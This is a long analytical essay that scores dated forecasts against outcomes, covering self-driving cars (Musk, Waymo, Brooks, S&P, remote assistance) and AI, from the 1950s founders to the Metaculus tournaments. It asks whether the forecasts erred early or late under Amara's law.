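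Underwood thought little of the technology at the time and said a person had to intervene in Google's car hundreds of times. Yet about 500 people in a wider poll, also reported in WardsAuto, agreed that the era of automated vehicles would begin in 2020. Waymo opened its service in October 2020. The forecast deserves little credit for this because almost anything could have counted as the start of an "era".

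### Who gets onto the lists

The table can't show how optimistic forecasters were on average, because most of its entries come from articles about failed predictions. Rinehart used to cite Musk's forecasts whenever he wanted to argue that AI hype was overblown. Gizmodo's article opens by listing promised cars that readers didn't have. Neither source includes people who didn't expect self-driving cars soon, although they may have been more typical. Fortune reported in October 2015 that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away.

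Those executives' forecast was either too late or too early, depending on what they meant by a commercial autonomous car. The table below scores five forecasts against three milestones and treats the executives' answer as exactly ten years.

| Forecast | Due | Public service (2020) | Ten cities (2026) | Private car (not reached) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | 2017 | +3 | +8 | ≥ +9 |
| Urmson, 2015 | 2019 | +1 | +6 | ≥ +7 |
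| McKinsey, 2017 | 2022 | −2 | +4 | ≥ +4 |
| Most car executives, 2015 | 2025 | −5 | 0 | ≥ +1 |
| Expert survey, about 2014 | 2030 | −10 | −5 | Not yet due |

Brin's remark is the most open to interpretation. A public service seems the fairest reading, because he said in the same speech that Google employees would test the cars first and the general public would get them "several years after that". If "people" could mean one passenger, Mahan's ride in 2015 fulfilled the forecast two years early. Urmson had been asked when people could buy the car, so the private-car column is the right one for his forecast. On that reading he was at least seven years too early, although Google opened a driverless taxi service only a year after the date he gave.

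The forecasts that came close were for limited self-driving. Honda promised a Level 3 car, which can drive itself in some conditions with a person ready to take over, and its Legend went on sale in March 2021, three months late. Gizmodo congratulates the company, while Rinehart includes it in a list of disappointments, among firms that had promised self-driving cars by 2020. Both assessments are defensible, since the car does drive itself, but only some of the time.

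McKinsey's consultants were right for a similar reason. They expected Level 4 vehicles within five years, but only for particular places and uses, and warned that proving them safe might take years. Waymo's service in Phoenix fit that description and opened about two years before the five years were up. A 2017 forecast that cars would drive themselves everywhere by 2022 would have been badly wrong.

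### Elon Musk's series

Musk has forecast full self-driving almost every year since 2014. His December 2015 forecast comes from an interview, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015), in which he called the problem much easier than people thought.

| Made | What Musk expected | Due | Minimum error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | Sleeping on the way to a destination | 2023 | +3 |
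| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | +9 |
| May 2017 | Sleeping at the wheel | May 2019 | +8 |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving | 2019 | +7 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 | 2020 | +6 |
| Jan 2021 | Greater reliability than a human driver | 2021 | +5 |
| Apr 2022 | Driving ability on a par with people's | 2022 | +4 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | 2023 | +3 |
| Apr 2025 | Sleeping on the way, in many US cities | 2025 | +1 |

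These nine forecasts amount to one error that Musk kept repeating, because the arrival of Tesla's first unsupervised private car, whenever it comes, will determine how far off nearly all of them were. Adding the eight that aren't in the earlier table would give 22 dated forecasts, nine of them by one man about one product. The shrinking errors don't show that his forecasts improved, because one that came due in 2025 has had only a year to be wrong.

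In December 2015, Musk expected the self-driving car in December 2017. In October 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, forecast the limited version for the second quarter of 2027. The date therefore moved by about nine and a half years while almost eleven years passed. Musk's 2014 forecast, his only long-range one, has the smallest stretch factor, 1.3 so far, but it was still too early.

Under the sequence reading of Amara's law, disappointment should eventually make forecasts too late. Musk's forecasts count against this reading, because ten years of missed dates didn't have that effect on them. But he had unusual reasons to stay optimistic, because Tesla has sold customers a "Full Self-Driving" package since 2016 on the promise of what it would later do. According to Rinehart, a former Tesla engineer has testified to helping stage a 2016 video of a car apparently driving itself, with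 Musk's full knowledge.

Musk's easier milestones slipped as well. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching it, even to charge it. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes a reader in 2026 who says that such a drive finally appears to have happened, but with people doing the charging. In April 2019 Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. The service began in June 2025 with about ten cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat, and first ran without monitors in January 2026. The first driverless taxi was therefore about five years late, and by early December 2026 Tesla had registered fewer than 2,000 robotaxis in Texas, its main market.

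Musk's temperament can't explain all of this. Hudson Labs (2026), a financial research company, compiled 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla on every subject, including the successful ones. Of the 46 predictions from 2019 to 2021, 43 have a clear result, and only eight of those came true on time. Seven of the 32 about ordinary business, such as factories and sales, came true on time, compared with one of the 11 about autonomy. That one concerned the release of test software that a driver had to supervise.

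The larger difference between Musk's self-driving forecasts and his other Tesla forecasts is in the length of the delays. Tesla opened its Berlin factory less than three months after the end of the year Musk had named, and held a battery event about six months late. The Cybertruck, a pickup due in late 2021, arrived two years late, taking about 1.9 times as long as forecast. Model Y production started months ahead of schedule. Musk's usual optimism, which resembles an ordinary planning fallacy, accounts for delays of months or a couple of years. Self-driving has taken at least nine years longer than the 2015 forecast, so most of that delay must come from the difficulty of self-driving itself.

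### Why the dates slipped

It is hard to judge from a good demonstration how much work remains. Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described what followed as a "march of nines". A car that gets through 90% of trips without a failure has one nine of reliability, and one that gets through 99% has two. Each extra nine takes about as much work as the one before.

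Crash figures give an idea of how many nines of reliability a car needs. Rinehart cites a study in which human drivers had 2.80 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 0.41. If each trip is ten miles, human drivers have one such crash in about 36,000 trips, or roughly four and a half nines. Waymo's cars have one in about 244,000, or a little under five and a half.

Suppose each nine of reliability takes two years. After two years the car completes 90% of its trips and looks nine-tenths finished, so a forecaster might expect the rest within months. But its developers have done less than a quarter of the work needed to match human drivers, and the car won't reach that level until about year nine. That pace is close to Karpathy's recollection that Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, although he wasn't sure of the number. Most failed trips don't end in an injury,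 so the example shows only the scale of the mistake, but a forecaster who judged a demonstration honestly could still be several years too early.

Rare situations make the later nines slow to reach. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The safety driver, who should have caught the error, was watching television on a phone. In another incident, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, and the company recalled its software. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, has said that something a driver might meet once in a lifetime happens to a large fleet every week or month. Engineers also need about ten times as much driving to measure a failure that is ten times rarer. By February 2026 Waymo (2026)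 had reported a tenfold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, but needed 127 million miles of driving to show it.

Regulation explains less of the delay than companies sometimes suggest. In June 2016 Musk predicted that the technology would be ready in less than two years and that regulators would need at least another year. The technology wasn't ready in two years, so regulators can't have caused that miss. Rules have affected where services open, though. Tesla still puts a safety driver in every taxi in the San Francisco Bay Area, because running without one would require it to give California data that it doesn't want to release, according to Lambert. Arizona passed laws to attract testing, but Waymo still took almost three years there to go from running minivans without test drivers to opening a service to the public.

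Accidents and money troubles came too late to explain most of the missed dates, but they help to explain why several companies quit. General Motors had already missed its 2019 date when one of its Cruise taxis dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in 2023. California suspended Cruise's licence, and General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 and Lyft followed in 2021, as the pandemic forced ride-hailing companies to cut costs. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Rinehart cites an estimate that investors had put at least $160 billion into the industry by then, so the forecasts for 2019 and 2020 didn't fail for lack of money.

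Cost matters more for the milestones that remain. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division has other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. A driverless taxi that works but loses money can fulfill a forecast about capability long before anyone has a reason to build the millions of cars needed to fulfill a forecast about deployment.

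## Did later and more sceptical self-driving forecasts come out too late?

Some sceptics named dates that were too late, but only for self-driving taxi services in limited areas. If Amara's law means that forecasts err early and then late, the missed dates of the late 2010s should have made forecasters too pessimistic from then on. There is little sign of that so far, partly because most of the pessimistic forecasts are not due until the 2030s.

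According to the market research firm S&P Global Mobility, excitement about self-driving cars peaked in 2018 and the mood changed around the start of 2020. If January 2020 is the dividing line, two prominent sceptics, Rodney Brooks and Matt Ridley, count as early forecasters, because both wrote around the end of 2017, when enthusiasm was near its height. Their forecasts can show whether sceptics were too sceptical, but not whether disappointment made forecasters that way.

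### The record since 2023

General Motors' Cruise was the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a large American city, and its collapse left Waymo well ahead of everyone else. Hong reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total. In February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and was giving over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October. Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that weekly rides had passed half a million by November.

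| Period | Waymo rides per week | Fleet | US cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | under 100,000 on average | – | 3 |
| 2025 | about 290,000 on average | about 2,000 in August | 5 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| October–November 2026 | over 500,000 | about 4,000 | 15 |

Rides more than tripled in 2025 but rose by only about a quarter between February and November 2026. California, which publishes the best data, accounts for roughly 70% of rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April. From the second quarter to the third, its mileage in the state rose 18% while its rides fell 3%. Its cars drove nearly half of their third-quarter miles there without a passenger.

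Freeways have been the main setback. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, suspended them nationwide in May 2026 after safety incidents, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into closed construction zones. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It still operates on ordinary streets, and in August the state's Public Utilities Commission approved a much larger service area (CPUC, 2026).

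No other American company is close. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle without a steering wheel and received a federal exemption in July 2026 to deploy up to 2,500 of them a year. It began its first paid rides in Las Vegas the following month, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Its San Francisco rides were still free. Tesla had fewer than 2,000 robotaxis registered in Texas in early December. In California it holds the kind of permit a limousine company needs, and a CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there.

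In China, Baidu, Didi and Pony AI had approval for tests and small services by 2023, and S&P Global Mobility expected the country to lead the world in volume. But the sceptics' most specific forecasts are about American cities, so they should be judged against American services.

### Brooks's dates

Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years when he published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, meaning the event would not happen before that year began.

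A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. If the first truly driverless taxi appeared in 2080, Brooks's prediction of "no earlier than 2032" would still be correct. His list can therefore show that he was too pessimistic, but not that he was too optimistic, unless the dates are also read as rough estimates of when he expected things to happen. Brooks sometimes reads them that way. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that the predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall.

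The table shows his five forecasts about driverless taxis. The last two columns give the outcome under two rules. One rule disqualifies any service whose cars can get help from a remote human, and the other accepts such services. The errors are calculated as if each named date were an estimate.

| Event | No earlier than | Remote help disqualifies | Remote help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Not reached | 2020 or 2023 (−0.2 or +2 years) |
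| Service in 10 major cities | 2025 | Not reached | February 2026 (+1 year) |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Service in one major city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Not reached | 2024 (−8 years) |
| Service on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not reached | Not reached |

The first forecast has two possible dates because Waymo's 2020 service covered Phoenix suburbs, which may not count as a major city, and San Francisco had a similar service in 2023. The second is also complicated because Brooks imagined cars that people would drive manually at other times, and nobody runs a service like that in ten cities. He now doubts that anyone will before 2050.

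If remote help is allowed, the order of events is more surprising than any single date. Brooks expected taxis with fixed stops to spread to 50 cities before any city had taxis that could pick people up anywhere. But San Francisco had a service close to the second, harder kind in 2024, when Waymo was in only three cities. Brooks underestimated what the cars would be able to do and slightly overestimated how quickly they would reach ten cities. The experts surveyed in about 2014 made the same two errors.

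Brooks declared the 50-city forecast correct in mid-2026, about 18 months before it was due. He reasoned in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo was going from five cities to ten in 2026 and couldn't possibly quintuple in 2027. That understated Waymo's progress, because it had reached ten cities in February and was in 15 by October. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September alone, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Even so, Brooks will almost certainly be right, because Waymo would have to more than triple its cities in 2027 to reach 50, and its website lists only 15 more as coming next.

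Brooks's other forecasts about cars suggest that a sceptic can still be too optimistic. In 2018 he predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US sales before 2027, and electric car enthusiasts called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, one of his few forecasts that set a latest date. He now thinks that forecast is at serious risk of being wrong, because no city, except perhaps Singapore, has considered such a ban.

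### Does remote help count?

Brooks's forecast was eight years too late only if Waymo's cars count as driverless. He argues that they don't, because in 2018 "self-driving" meant a car that went wherever it was told with no further human input. The companies have since delivered a service that looks the same to a passenger but relies on people out of sight. He acknowledges that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had not expected until 2032, and puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing".

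Some of the people Brooks has in mind are remote workers, who look through a car's cameras and tell it, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Others are gig workers, who earn around $20 to shut a door that a passenger left open. Brooks also describes meeting an empty Waymo on the street outside his house, where a delivery truck was unloading. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and he stood in its way each time. It then turned around, and he infers that a remote worker had told it to.

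A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the fleet could depend on this help. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. By about 5 pm the requests were arriving faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service within an hour. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, where 829 of its vehicles operated that day.

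The company's best evidence on the other side, from the same filing, is that more than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says its remote staff give advice. It told Congress that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a separate team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car.

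Staffing figures suggest that Waymo's vehicles get little help from remote workers. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. Together they worked about 11,800 hours a week, while the fleet gave 400,000 rides. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, whereas a taxi driver works for the whole ride and the time spent driving empty before it.

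Brooks writes that remote workers are believed to step in every few miles. If that meant every three miles, each worker would have had to answer a request about every 32 seconds, day and night. That seems unlikely, though quick yes-or-no confirmations might make it possible. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles and four per 100 rides. The true rate of help could be higher. The CPUC counts only stops of at least two minutes as stoppages, so if Hubbard's figure uses that definition, it leaves out every request that staff answered sooner.

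Nobody outside the companies can determine the rate. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven operators about their remote staff. His office argues in *The Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report* that using remote staff raises questions about how autonomous the cars are. All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. If a car can follow dangerous advice, the remote worker is sometimes helping to drive it.

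Still, allowing remote help seems the fairer rule for the 2032 forecast. Brooks's original note compared the service to what "Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today", which concerns what passengers get. He also allowed remote operators in the 50-city forecast. If both forecasts allow remote help, he was right about the 50 cities and eight years too late about the first service with arbitrary stops. Under the strict rule, the 2032 forecast would not count as too late even if robotaxis replaced every taxi driver in the country, as long as the cars occasionally needed remote help.

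Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and found that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his own door. This also counts in his favour, since a strict judge could say that such stops are not yet arbitrary. But the gap between this service and an ordinary taxi is small, and the forecast would still be too late if that gap closed at any time before 2032.

### The case that self-driving is far from solved

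Andrej Karpathy, the former Tesla engineer, made a broader argument than Brooks's in October 2025, saying that driverless taxis in chosen cities are a small part of what people meant by self-driving cars. He sees the goal as self-driving so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence, and he thought it was not yet near. He also suspected that the companies had hidden the human driver more than they had removed the need for one, though he stressed that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo.

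The service is still small, which supports him. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in February 2026. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for roughly one mile in every 15,000. The company decides which streets its cars may use and maintains detailed maps of them, which would be much harder to do for a whole country. Asked in 2025 when robotaxis would do more of America's driving than people do, the Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke said he didn't know whether it would happen in his lifetime.

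Some of the evidence for this argument soon went out of date. In 2025, sceptics said Waymo's fleet of about 2,000 vehicles seemed far too small for a company that had solved self-driving. The fleet doubled in the next 14 months. Brooks noted in January 2026 that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow, and it opened in Denver that September. Its first winter there will be a better test of whether it can operate in snow.

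The safety figures also suggest that the cars are more than a demonstration. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. But a good average doesn't mean that the cars can cope with everything. They were also driving into freeway construction zones, which human drivers usually recognise.

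Brooks's 2032 forecast was too late, but he and Karpathy could both still be right about how much remains to be done, because the forecast covered only one city and most of the remaining work concerns other places.

### Forecasts that are due later

S&P Global Mobility's 2023 outlook is the clearest example of a forecast made after the disappointment. Its analysts interviewed carmakers and suppliers, and looked at regulation, costs and what buyers would pay. They expected robotaxis to stay within well-mapped areas and private cars to need an attentive driver for at least another decade. The outlook included these forecasts:

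| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No car on sale that can drive itself everywhere | Until 2035 | None on sale |
| Under 6% of new cars and other light vehicles have any Level 4 function | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Fewer than 800,000 vehicles sold worldwide for robotaxi services | 2035 | Waymo plans to add about 12,000 in 2027 |
| Volumes in the hundreds of thousands "quite likely" | Before 2030 | Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles |

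None of these forecasts can be judged yet, but rough calculations show how they might turn out. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If the number it adds each year then grew by about 70% annually, Waymo alone would add 800,000 in 2035, and S&P's ceiling would prove too low. That would take eight straight years of very fast growth, though Waymo would need to add fewer vehicles to pass the ceiling if other companies' purchases were counted too.

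The forecast for the years before 2030 may turn out too high instead. It doesn't specify which vehicles it covers, but the context suggests robotaxis. If Waymo met its target for 2027 and kept multiplying its fleet by 2.5 each year, it would have 125,000 vehicles at the end of 2029, barely enough to reach the forecast range. That growth would be very ambitious, and Waymo's record on recent targets doesn't inspire much confidence. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo said that new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By late October it was in 15 American cities and had yet to start overseas.

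Ridley's forecast is unusual because it applies Amara's law directly. In the 2017 column, he described hearing claims that lorry and Uber drivers would soon be redundant. He would "almost guarantee" that ten years later there would be many reports that reality had fallen short of those claims and that there were more driving jobs than ever. Ten years after that, he expected autonomous vehicles to be "popping up everywhere" and the pessimism to look foolish.

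The first half of Ridley's forecast has held up, except that the gloomy reports came early. Gizmodo mocked the missed promises in 2021, and S&P Global Mobility described the hype as fading in 2023, four years before Ridley's date. His claim about jobs isn't due until 2027, but a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis can't have replaced more than a tiny fraction of America's millions of professional drivers.

The second half of Ridley's forecast is due in 2037, and its accuracy depends on what "everywhere" means. If 15 cities are enough, the recovery has come about ten years early. If it requires driverless cars in ordinary towns and on motorways, 2037 may still be too early. In either case, disappointment and success overlapped more than he suggested. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, the same year that Waymo's San Francisco service began to resemble an ordinary taxi service.

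### Does the sign change?

The table below combines the dated forecasts of fast arrival, including all of Musk's, with those of the car executives and Brooks that can be scored. The scores allow remote help and are based on the assumption that the executives meant a taxi service. The table omits Brooks's forecast for a service with fixed stops, whose error changes sign depending on whether the Phoenix suburbs count.

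| Forecast made | Number too early | Errors (years) | Number too late | Errors (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2014 | 4 | +3 to at least +11 | 1 | −10 |
| 2015–2016 | 7 | at least +5 to at least +9 | 1 | −5 |
| 2017–2019 | 5 | +0.2 to at least +8 | 2 | −2 and −8 |
| 2020–2025 | 5 | at least +1 to at least +6 | 0 | – |

Forecasts that were too early appear in every period. The four that were too late all come from before 2020, the opposite of what the sequence reading predicts. But the last row is weak evidence against that reading, because all five of its forecasts are Musk's, and S&P's forecasts are still open. An unknown number of people also lost interest after 2020 and never named a date.

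The table would list more enthusiastic forecasts if it included every executive's promise. Brooks tracks 20 predictions from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. Several probably duplicate forecasts already in the table, so adding them would count the same mistakes twice.

Whether a forecast was too early or too late depended more on the milestone it predicted than on the year it was made. All four forecasts that gave too late a date were about taxi services in limited areas. Most of those that gave too early a date were about private cars, mass production or a majority of rides, and none of these milestones has been reached.

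Looking only at forecasts for a public taxi service, the errors seem to follow the horizon reading instead:

| Forecaster | Made | Horizon (years) | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin | 2012 | 5 | +3 |
| McKinsey | 2017 | 5 | −2 |
| Most car executives | 2015 | 10 | −5 |
| Brooks | 2018 | 14 | −8 |
| Expert survey | About 2014 | 16 | −10 |

This pattern is almost automatic. Forecasters named different years, but the service opened only once, in 2020, or in 2024 by Brooks's tougher definition. A forecast was too early if it named a date before the opening and too late if it named one after. People with longer horizons usually named later dates, which made their errors more negative. Forecasts of any single event will show a similar pattern if forecasters disagree about its date, whether or not they share a bias.

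The two largest negative errors also come from forecasts for 2030 and 2032, which could not have been proved too early by 2026. Without those two, three taxi forecasts remain. One was three years too early, and the others were two and five years too late.

Musk is an exception to the sequence reading, and Brooks's 2032 date shows that a well-informed sceptic can be far too late. These two cases from one technology don't show how common such errors are. The forecasts in the tables are judged against the same few outcomes, most of which depend on Waymo. If Alphabet had closed Waymo in 2023, Brooks might have had no error, and some of the forecasts that now look too late would look too early.

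The closest thing to direct support for the sequence reading is a forecast that was slightly too late. In January 2026 Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year, and it got there in February. A sceptic looking less than a year ahead was too late, as the sequence reading predicts and the horizon reading doesn't. But Brooks was mostly repeating Waymo's own plan, and he was off by only months. The sequence reading would have much stronger support if a car that could drive itself everywhere went on sale before 2035, because S&P's forecast would then be too late after a decade in which nearly everyone had been too early.

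## Have AI forecasts come out too early, too late, or both?

AI forecasts have come out both too early and too late, but in the opposite order from what the horizon reading of Amara's law predicts. The long-range AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were decades too early, while most short-range forecasts since 2022 about what AI can do were too late. The main exceptions among recent forecasters are company leaders, whose dates have tended to be slightly too early. Nobody has yet built a system that matches people at all intellectual work, so forecasts of human-level AI are either too early or unresolved.

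### Simon, Good and the first generation

AI became a research field around the time of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and some of its founders expected machines to match human thinking within a couple of decades. Muehlhauser (2016) traced their best-known predictions to the original texts. The table scores the dated ones and, for forecasts that are still unresolved, shows the minimum error as of December 2026. It counts Marvin Minsky's "generation" as 30 years. The mathematician I.J. Good used "ultraintelligent machine" to mean one that far surpasses the intellect of the cleverest person.

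| Made | Forecast | Due | Error (years) | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | +30 | 4.0 |
| 1960 | Simon: machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | ≥ +46 | ≥ 3.3 |
| 1962 | Good: machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | ≥ +48 | ≥ 4.0 |
| 1965 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 2000 | ≥ +26 | ≥ 1.7 |
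| 1967 | Minsky: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | ≥ +29 | ≥ 2.0 |
| 1970 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | ≥ +32 | ≥ 2.3 |

Only the chess forecast has been resolved, so only its error is final. The other five forecasts, made by three men, amount to one error because a single invention would settle nearly all of them.

Simon's 1960 sentence is less extreme in context. He thought that people would keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He was therefore forecasting what machines would be able to do, and did not expect them to do all of it. His date was still too early, because in 1980 machines were far from able to do every kind of work that people could.

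In 1959, Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put its arrival between 1972 and 1989. Today's AI systems arguably meet that description, but they took more than three times as long as his central guess. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, he also pushed back his predicted date for an ultraintelligent machine by 16 years.

The table leaves out the most notorious forecast of the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many other errors, including a reference to "Ronald Turing". Including the quotation could therefore add a failed forecast that he may never have made.

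Some people at the time were more careful. Licklider, who later published the earliest known version of Amara's maxim, wrote in 1960 about a period in which people and computers would think together before machines could think alone. An Air Force study group had implied that this period would last about 15 years, but Licklider thought it might last 10 or 500.

In the first survey of experts, in 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early. The 42% were right, but their answer was safe because any date after 2022 would fit it.

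According to Muehlhauser, excitement about general AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and afterwards few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said it would take five to 500 years. If forecasts err early and then late, those made in this period of disappointment should be too late, but hardly any gave a date. The boom in "expert systems" in the early 1980s doesn't provide the missing forecasts, because it was mainly about narrow commercial products.

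### Ninety-five predictions of one event

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a much larger set. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. By 2012, fifteen had failed and the rest were unresolved. Many still are, because the median predicted date is 2030.

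If human-level AI arrives in 2030, about half of these forecasts will have been too early and half too late. Those that were too late will mostly be the ones with long horizons, but that would happen whenever people disagree about the date of a single event, as with the robotaxi forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 forecasts they attributed to experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. They concluded that experts forecast no differently from amateurs, or from people who had already been proved wrong, but both comparisons have problems.

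The comparison with amateurs rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, and so had put Good and Ray Kurzweil in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept this. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly:

| Group | Forecast 10–25 years | Forecast over 75 years |
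|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers trying to build general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. This resembles the planning fallacy experiments, in which students were optimistic about their own work and observers were not. But self-selection could also explain the difference, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

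The comparison with failed forecasts is weak because a forecast can fail by 2012 only if its predicted date has passed. As AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains, failed forecasts should therefore have shorter horizons than the rest. If the later forecasts have similar horizons to the failed ones, they must include fewer long forecasts than the earlier set did. The similarity is therefore no evidence that the later forecasts share the same flaws.

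AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection, with duplicates removed and 65 forecasts left. All six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic than the overall median wait of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. After that, the typical predicted wait hardly changed, and it was similar in forecasts made before and after 2000.

The whole collection probably leans towards early dates, because people who expect something dramatic soon have more reason to announce it. When AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were roughly a decade later.

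### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Some critics suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people's most hopeful predictions fall at the latest date they could still expect to be alive. If this were true, predicted dates for AI would depend more on the forecasters' ages than on the prospects for AI.

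Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. In only 12 of these, or 22%, was the predicted date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around the expected death, 17% would have been that close by chance.

AI Impacts used forecasters' ages to test the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would forecast a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so age and wait would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017. *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, although smaller informal analyses had seemed to support it.

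These tests don't rule out the looser claim that people like to predict a date within their own lifetime. A young researcher who expects AI in 20 years is predicting such a date, whatever the motive.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournament forecasts are easier to score because the organisers write precise questions with deadlines. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters could win prize money for accuracy. The questions had horizons of six months to several years.

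A Metaculus forecast gives a range of possible values and the probability of each. Prieto checked where the true value fell within that range. If forecasters are unbiased, the true value should fall equally often in each of ten equally probable parts of the range. If it keeps landing near the top, forecasters are expecting too little progress.

Prieto found no overall bias across the questions because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on *benchmarks*, standard tests for comparing AI systems, and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as technology companies' market value, though chance could explain that. The gap between benchmarks and the other categories was too large to be due to chance.

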